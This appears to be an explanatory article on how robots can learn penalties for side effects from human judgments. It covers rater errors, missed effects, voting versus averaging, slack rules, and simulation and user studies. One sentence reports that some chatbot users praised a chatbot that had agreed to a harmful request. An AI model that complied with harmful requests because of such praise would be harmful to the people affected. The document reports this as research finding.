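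People can differ consistently for reasons other than their values. Someone may misread a question the same way every time, use low numbers for everything, or repeatedly overlook a broken vase in a picture. Researchers can check for oversights by pointing out the effect and asking again. A rater who then objects had made an error, while one who still doesn't mind probably has a different view. Researchers can check for different assumptions by specifying the room, how often the effect occurs and how much extra time it takes to avoid. Yes-or-no choices avoid differences in how people use numbers. A changed answer may reflect experience rather than error, since an owner who has lived with a robot for months may have learned how easily stains come out.

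The evidence so far suggests that both readings are partly right, and that how much each matters depends on the side effect. One shared penalty loses little where nearly everyone gives the same answer, as with the easy kidney choices. Near people's limits, the kidney results suggest that it is worth asking people again. They also suggest that more than half of the disagreement would remain even if each person answered with perfect consistency, and a majority vote would override those remaining differences.

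Researchers could measure the same shares for side effects without using a robot. They could describe twenty effects to a group of owners, state how much longer a robot would take to avoid each one, and ask which effects the owners would accept. Two weeks later, they could ask the same people the same questions in a different order.

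## How many judgments a learned penalty needs, and of what kind

An agent that learns a penalty has to turn people's inconsistent and conflicting answers into a number. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't reveal effects that people overlook, and it can't produce one number that suits owners who want different things.

The same example can show all three faults. A robot can push a box over a rug in 10 minutes or go round the rug in 14. Its owner dislikes the dirt as much as 5 extra minutes, so the true penalty is 5. The totals are

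10 + 5 = 15 over the rug, against 14 for the detour

so a robot that counts one unit of penalty as one minute should take the detour.

### Random mistakes

Suppose people label the robot's actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three labels is wrong if at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

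The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance that one label is wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

If 20% of labels are wrong, a few repeats are enough for most purposes. If 40% are wrong, it takes about 100 labels of the same choice to bring the error down to 2%. People are least consistent about close choices, so the choices that need the most repeats are often the least useful to label. For example, if the owner's true penalty were 4.1, choosing the wrong route would leave her worse off by only a tenth of a minute.

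These figures assume that the agent takes a vote. If it averages the labels, random mistakes do lasting damage. Suppose each minute is one move, the short route has nine moves on bare floor and one on the rug, and a disapproved move gets a penalty of 5. When 20% of labels are wrong, the average penalty for a move on the rug is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the average for a harmless move on bare floor is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The learned penalties are then

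9 × 1 + 4 = 13 over the rug, against 14 × 1 = 14 for the detour

and the rug looks like the cleaner route. More labels would only bring the averages closer to 4 and 1. A majority vote would bring them to 5 and 0, which are correct.

### Effects that people miss

Now suppose the owner makes no random mistakes but fails to notice the dirt 40% of the time. The robot records a penalty of 5 when she complains and 0 when she doesn't, so it learns an average of 0.6 × 5 = 3. It then estimates the rug route's total at 13, less than the detour's 14, and dirties the rug. The same happens at any miss rate above 20%, because the learned penalty is then below 4.

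Here extra labels make the agent less likely to choose correctly, because it becomes more certain of the wrong penalty. With one label, it has a 60% chance of recording a penalty of 5 and choosing correctly. The chance that the average exceeds 4 falls to 22% with three labels and 7% with nine.

Voting helps only under narrow conditions. If nine people watched the same push and each independently had a 40% chance of missing the dirt, the majority would report it 73% of the time. But few owners have eight other people to watch their robot. When the miss rate is above half, voting raises it. The programmers who checked an agent's code missed 55% of its silent defects, and at that rate a majority of nine would miss 62%.

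People's misses are often not independent either. If 40% of the dirty patches are under a sofa, every rater misses those and sees the rest. The raters then agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but the learned penalty is still 3. So high agreement between raters can't rule out a shared error.

To correct the penalty, a designer needs to know the miss rate. She could have the robot leave dirt in known places and count how often owners report it. If they miss 40% of it, the corrected penalty is

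3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5

With 40 such tests, the corrected figure would be above 4 about 96% of the time, and the robot would then choose the right route. So 40 inspected cases are more useful here than any number of further complaints. But the designer would have to repeat the tests for each kind of effect, since detection varied from one defect to another in the code experiment.

### Owners who want different things

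Suppose 60% of owners have a penalty of 5 for the dirt and the other 40% have a penalty of 2. Everyone notices the dirt and answers consistently. An owner in the larger group is worse off by the equivalent of one minute if the robot crosses the rug (15 instead of 14), and an owner in the smaller group is worse off by the equivalent of two minutes if it takes the detour (14 instead of 12).

| Penalty the robot uses | Route | Owners given the wrong route | Average loss |
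|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's, 5 | Detour | 40% | 0.8 minutes |
| The average, 3.8 | Rug | 60% | 0.6 minutes |
| Each owner's own | Depends on the owner | None | 0 |

Asking more owners would not change either shared penalty. The average penalty does less total harm than the majority's, but it gives most people the wrong route. Real opinions can be split this evenly. In the 2021 survey, 57% would tolerate hard braking, so a car that followed the majority would be wrong for the other 43%.

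An owner's own answers are worth far more than a stranger's in this situation. A standard way to combine them is to start from the group's average and give the owner's answers a weight of

n / (n + r)

where n is the number of answers she has given and r is the variance of one person's answers from one occasion to the next, divided by the variance between people. In the kidney experiment, people's own inconsistency explained a little under half of their disagreement, which would make r slightly less than 1. If r is 1, one answer from the owner counts as much as the whole group's average, three answers get three quarters of the weight and five get five sixths. Side effects may have a different r, but unless it is very large, the owner needs to answer only a handful of questions about each effect.

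### How much delay the owner will accept

The example so far uses the weighted rule. Under the slack rule, a slack of 3 limits the robot to 13 minutes, which rules out the detour. A penalty of 500 would make no difference. With a slack of 4 or more, the robot takes the detour even if the penalty is 0.1.

A questionnaire about severity therefore can't determine which route the robot should take under the slack rule, however many people fill it in. It also needs a separate question about delay. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of a user's possible answer: "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". For the box, that means a limit of 12 minutes, and the rug gets dirty. The owner might have said 40% if she had known that two more minutes would keep the rug clean.

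Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a slack requires a deep understanding of the tradeoff, and suggest showing the user solutions for a range of slack values. In the example, the robot would offer 10 minutes with dirt or 14 without. If the owner chooses 14, her penalty must be above 4 and her slack at least 4, so this one choice is enough to apply either rule to this decision. It doesn't show what she would choose if the detour took 20 minutes.

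The two rules are also vulnerable to different faults. With a slack of 4, the owner who misses 40% of the dirt still gets the right route, because the slack rule only needs a learned penalty above zero, and the penalty here is 3. But one mistaken complaint about a harmless stretch of floor will make the same rule send the robot on a four-minute detour, if nothing on the other route has drawn a complaint.

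### What 500 judgments achieved in simulation

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* tested several kinds of feedback in simulation, and the 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives the full results. In one test, a robot pushed a box across a 15-by-15 grid, where pushing it over some surfaces caused a mild or severe side effect. In a second test, a car drove through puddles and could avoid splashing by slowing down, but each slow move counted twice as much against it. The researchers increased the number of judgments in steps up to 7,000.

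When the robot could avoid side effects, 500 judgments of randomly chosen actions were enough to produce a large reduction in them. This held for exact penalties and for strict approval, in which the simulated person rejects every action that has a side effect. Corrections needed the fewest judgments. Lenient approval did less well because it contained no information about mild effects. Even when the researchers supplied more demonstrations, these did not always minimise side effects, because they left out parts of the grid and sometimes showed routes longer than the slack allowed.

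The figure of 500 judgments depends heavily on how simply the robot represented the room. It predicted penalties only from whether it was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on. That makes six combinations, so 500 judgments averaged about 83 for each, before dividing them among the possible moves. A home has far more than three surfaces. When the researchers removed the surface from the robot's inputs, it learned less well from every kind of feedback. The person could see the rug, but the robot couldn't tell an approved push over bare floor from a rejected push over the rug. It therefore received contradictory labels for what looked like the same action, which extra judgments can't resolve.

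Strict approval also did worse when the robot could not avoid side effects. The reason is that it gives every rejected action the same penalty, which in these tests was the highest one, 10. Suppose one route crosses three mildly affected squares and another crosses two severely affected ones. The true penalties are

3 × 5 = 15 for the mild route, against 2 × 10 = 20 for the severe one

but strict approval teaches the robot that they are 30 and 20, so it takes the worse route. Lenient approval gives 0 and 20 and gets the order right. An agent that can always find a clean route needs only yes-or-no answers, but one that has to choose between harms needs to learn how bad each is.

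The researchers also tried a weighted rule with penalties learned from exact answers. It performed poorly at every budget, although it sometimes came close to the best possible result when given perfect penalties. This fits the rug example, in which a moderate error in the penalty changes the weighted rule's choice but not the slack rule's. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to adapt the weighted method, which others had designed for different assumptions.

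### Generalizing from one square to the next

In their 2021 box-pushing test, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had a robot follow its usual route through a room with a rug and a vase. A simulated person approved or rejected the robot's actions, giving up to 500 judgments. The robot then ruled out the rejected actions and planned a new route.

The robot dirtied the rug about as much as one that had never asked, because each rejection applied to only one action in one place, and the robot could then choose another that was just as bad or worse. The room had 225 squares, and the robot could be on each with or without the box, so there were 450 situations with several possible moves in each. All 500 judgments concerned the robot's usual route, so most of the room went unjudged.

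A second version used the same 500 judgments to train a model that predicted which other actions the person would reject, and this reduced the side effects. However, in a test with nearly identical settings that the team reported in 2022, feedback failed even with such a model. Saisubramanian and colleagues give two reasons. The robot's description of the room covered only its position and whether it was pushing the box, so it left out the rugs. The new routes also exceeded the slack, which the researchers had set to zero, so the robot ignored the feedback and went back to its original route. The benefit of generalizing in 2021 may therefore be fragile. The 2022 result also shows the problem with not asking about delay, since the simulated person gave 500 judgments about the rug but the robot was allowed no extra time to act on them.

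In the same tests, changing the room instead required much less information. After watching at most five runs, a simulated user could pick a change, such as covering the rug, that prevented the side effect without altering the robot's route. The simulated user had to predict the robot's behaviour from those runs, which could be harder for a real person.

The number of judgments people must give grows with the number of machines. The 2021 driving test simulated up to 300 cars, each with its own budget of 500 judgments. For 300 cars, that is 150,000 judgments, which would take about 208 hours at five seconds each. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this impractical. Cars that shared judgments would need fewer, if their passengers objected to the same side effects.

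The tests also suggest roughly how much slack an owner would have to allow. In box-pushing and puddle problems with a clean route, the necessary slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. In a later test with potholes, a slack of 25% avoided all the side effects. An owner who answered "20% slower" would usually have avoided side effects in the box-pushing and puddle problems, but the agent might still have hit some potholes.

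### What the simulations assume about people

A program, not a person, answered the questions in these tests. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, call it an oracle, meaning that it always gives the correct answer. It therefore makes none of the errors a person might make by overlooking a dirty square, changing their mind or getting bored.

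Other, less obvious assumptions are that the side effect always occurs when the robot takes a certain action in a certain place, that it is visible at once, that the penalty for a route is the sum of the penalties for its actions, and that a single user has one fixed tolerance. Another assumption is that the user can judge an action from the robot's own description of it, but finding descriptions that people can interpret is largely an open problem, according to the 2020 overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues.

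In the approval tests, the robot also never asked about the same action twice. Repeating a question is the simplest way to find a real person's mistakes, though it would be wasted on an oracle. Without repeats, the 2020 method would have to rely on similar actions to cancel out errors, and it predicts penalties with a form of regression, which tends towards the average label. At an error rate of 20%, it would be prone to the problem described earlier, giving each harmless move a small penalty. The model in the 2021 test sorted actions into acceptable and unacceptable, which works more like a vote than an average.

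The researchers acknowledged this gap in 2022, writing that people respond slowly and can't guarantee accurate feedback. They left methods that handle this for future work. So 500 is best read as a lower limit for a very simple room. Such gaps are common in the field. A review of research on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024 found that fewer than half of the proposed methods had been tested on people other than their inventors.

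### Eight people with 100 ratings each

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) cite that review in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, and they did test their method with people. Eight participants watched short clips of simulated robots and rated how well each one moved. Seven gave 100 ratings to a robot arm that reaches for a target, and six gave 100 to a one-legged robot that hops. They could choose how many rating classes to use.

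Participants chose to use between 4 and 12 classes. They used them very unevenly, and some people put only one clip in a class. Clips with similar simulator scores often received different ratings. The simulated ratings that researchers usually rely on don't have these irregularities. In this study, they were evenly spread and followed the score exactly.

A rating carries less information when people use the classes unevenly. A yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to go either way carries one bit, and a rating in one of four equally common classes carries two. But if a person puts 85 of 100 clips in one class and 10, 4 and 1 in the others, each rating carries only about 0.8 bits on average, less than an evenly split yes-or-no answer.

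The rare class matters most for side effects, because a clip of the broken vase would belong to it. The learning method repeatedly takes one clip from each class and checks whether its predictions put them in the right order. If a class has only one clip, that clip appears in every check, and no other clip in the class can offset a mistake in rating it.

A random sample may also contain no serious effects. If an effect occurs in 1 of every 100 actions, a random sample of 100 will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 300 judgments, and even then the sample will probably contain only a few examples. A designer would do better to show raters serious effects deliberately than to rely on random sampling.

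Despite the uneven ratings, the robots learned nearly as well from people as from simulated ratings. One reason may be that the method uses only the order of the classes, so it doesn't matter whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Another may be that Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, so participants didn't all have to use the scale the same way. But the participants were judging how well the robot did its task, and people probably disagree less about that than about dirt on a rug.

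The participants found the work easy, rating their overall workload at 2.05 and their feeling of insecurity at 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were less sure that they had done it well, rating their success at 4.86. They did not compare clips in pairs, which is the more common method but requires more viewing, since 100 comparisons mean watching 200 clips.

Rating whole runs also lets a learned penalty reflect how an owner weighs side effects against delay. If she rates a clean run of 14 minutes above a dirty one of 10, the agent can infer that avoiding the dirt is worth more than 4 minutes to her, without asking her for a number. But it can't tell from a low rating which action she disliked.

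### Prompting people or waiting for them to speak

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared two ways of collecting judgments from people while they work. Participants spent up to 15 minutes in a virtual workshop, sorting crates that a robot delivered. They could give the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to say whether it had kept enough distance. A robot that passes too close while doing its job correctly causes a side effect, even though nothing is damaged.

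One group of 23 people opened the question whenever they wanted. For the other group of 21, the question appeared automatically after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

| | Person starts | System asks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Average share of thumbs-up | 78% | 93% |
| Approximate number of objections per person | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The last row is only an estimate, since it multiplies the two averages. It suggests that people who could choose when to answer gave fewer answers but more objections. Their answers also matched what they said about safety in a later questionnaire much better than the prompted answers did. The difference in the strength of this link was 1.0 in the researchers' model, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain. There was weaker evidence that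 volunteered answers tracked how close the robot had come to colliding with the participant. The groups did not differ clearly in workload or time spent per answer.

Coroiu and colleagues conclude that feedback should come soon after the event that caused it. Their experiment can't rule out other explanations, as they partly acknowledge. The prompt always came just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have felt pleased with it. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so "sufficient" was always technically true. And 93% of the prompted answers were positive, which left little variation to compare with the questionnaire. A prompt straight after a close pass might have worked as well as waiting.

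The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. That makes sense for studying the answers, but if one of these people had a robot at home, it would learn nothing from its owner.

Volunteered comments have their own bias. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback people gave chatbots without being asked. Negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, while praise was rare. Praise was not always a good sign, because some users gave it to encourage a chatbot that had agreed to a harmful request.

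An agent also has to recognise such a comment as feedback. Two researchers who labelled the same conversations agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60 for detailed categories and 0.74 for positive, negative or none. But when Liu and colleagues had a language model label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. That model, GPT-4o-mini, is now old, and a current one would probably find more. Misses of this kind multiply. If the rug's owner notices the dirt 60% of the time, always complains, and the robot recognises 36% of her complaints, it learns a penalty of

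5 × 0.6 × 0.36 ≈ 1.1

Training a new model on the content of recognised complaints improved its answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### Burden and blind spots

At five seconds each, a person doing nothing else would take 42 minutes to give 500 approvals and almost ten hours to give 7,000. At the rates in the virtual workshop, collecting 500 answers would take about 54 sessions if people were prompted and about 95 if they had to volunteer them. The users surveyed about software agents considered an unnecessary question one of the mildest failures, but they were not rating an agent that asks hundreds of them.

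| Kind of judgment | What the person has to do | What the agent fails to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty for an action | Put a number on each one | Anything the person can't put a number on |
| Strict approval | Say yes or no to actions out of context | Which effects are worse |
| Lenient approval | The same | Which actions have mild effects |
| Correction | Watch the whole run and name a better action | Effects the person overlooks, and which other actions were fine |
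| Demonstration | Do the job from start to finish | Effects in places the person didn't go |
| Rating of a whole run | Watch one run and choose a class | Which action caused a low rating |
| Comparison of two runs | Watch both and choose one | How much better it was, and whether both were bad |
| Answer to a prompt | Stop working when asked | Effects that occur between prompts |
| Volunteered answer | Notice the effect and take the trouble to respond | Effects the person misses or puts up with |

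Corrections looked best in the simulations because each one carries a lot of information, but the count of judgments leaves out the time spent watching. If a robot cleans for 40 minutes and makes two mistakes, its owner spends 40 minutes to give two corrections, so the robot may save her no time. The simulations also assumed that she would catch every mistake, which is the assumption a bored person is least likely to meet.

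A robot can explore in a simulator instead of asking people, which also worked well in the 2022 results. But somebody still has to program the penalties into the simulator, and those penalties should come from people's judgments.

### A budget for one owner

The calculations support dividing the work among paid raters, the manufacturer and the owner. Paid raters can supply the judgments most people agree on, such as whether breaking a vase is acceptable, and examples of rare effects. The manufacturer can measure how often people miss each effect. The owner then has to answer only the questions that owners disagree about and whose answers could change what the robot does. For example, if no detour takes more than 4 minutes, she doesn't need to say whether her penalty for dirt is 5 or 50, because the robot would act the same way.

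Suppose five such choices remain, each of the form "10 minutes with dirt on the rug or 14 without", and the owner answers wrongly 20% of the time. If she answers each question five times, a majority is right for any one of them with a probability of 94%, and for all five with a probability of

0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73

That takes 25 answers. With nine answers to each question, or 45 in all, the probability rises to about 0.91. Most of the remaining mistakes would involve options she finds nearly equal. A separate question about the longest delay she would accept adds a few more answers.

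The total is less than a tenth of the 500 judgments in the simulations, but it is right only if her mistakes are independent. Five answers in a row on the same evening would mostly repeat the first one, so the robot should spread its questions over several weeks. Preferably, it should ask just after the effect occurs and point out the dirt so she can't miss it. If two people share the home, each has to answer, and the robot may need a different penalty depending on whose rug it is.
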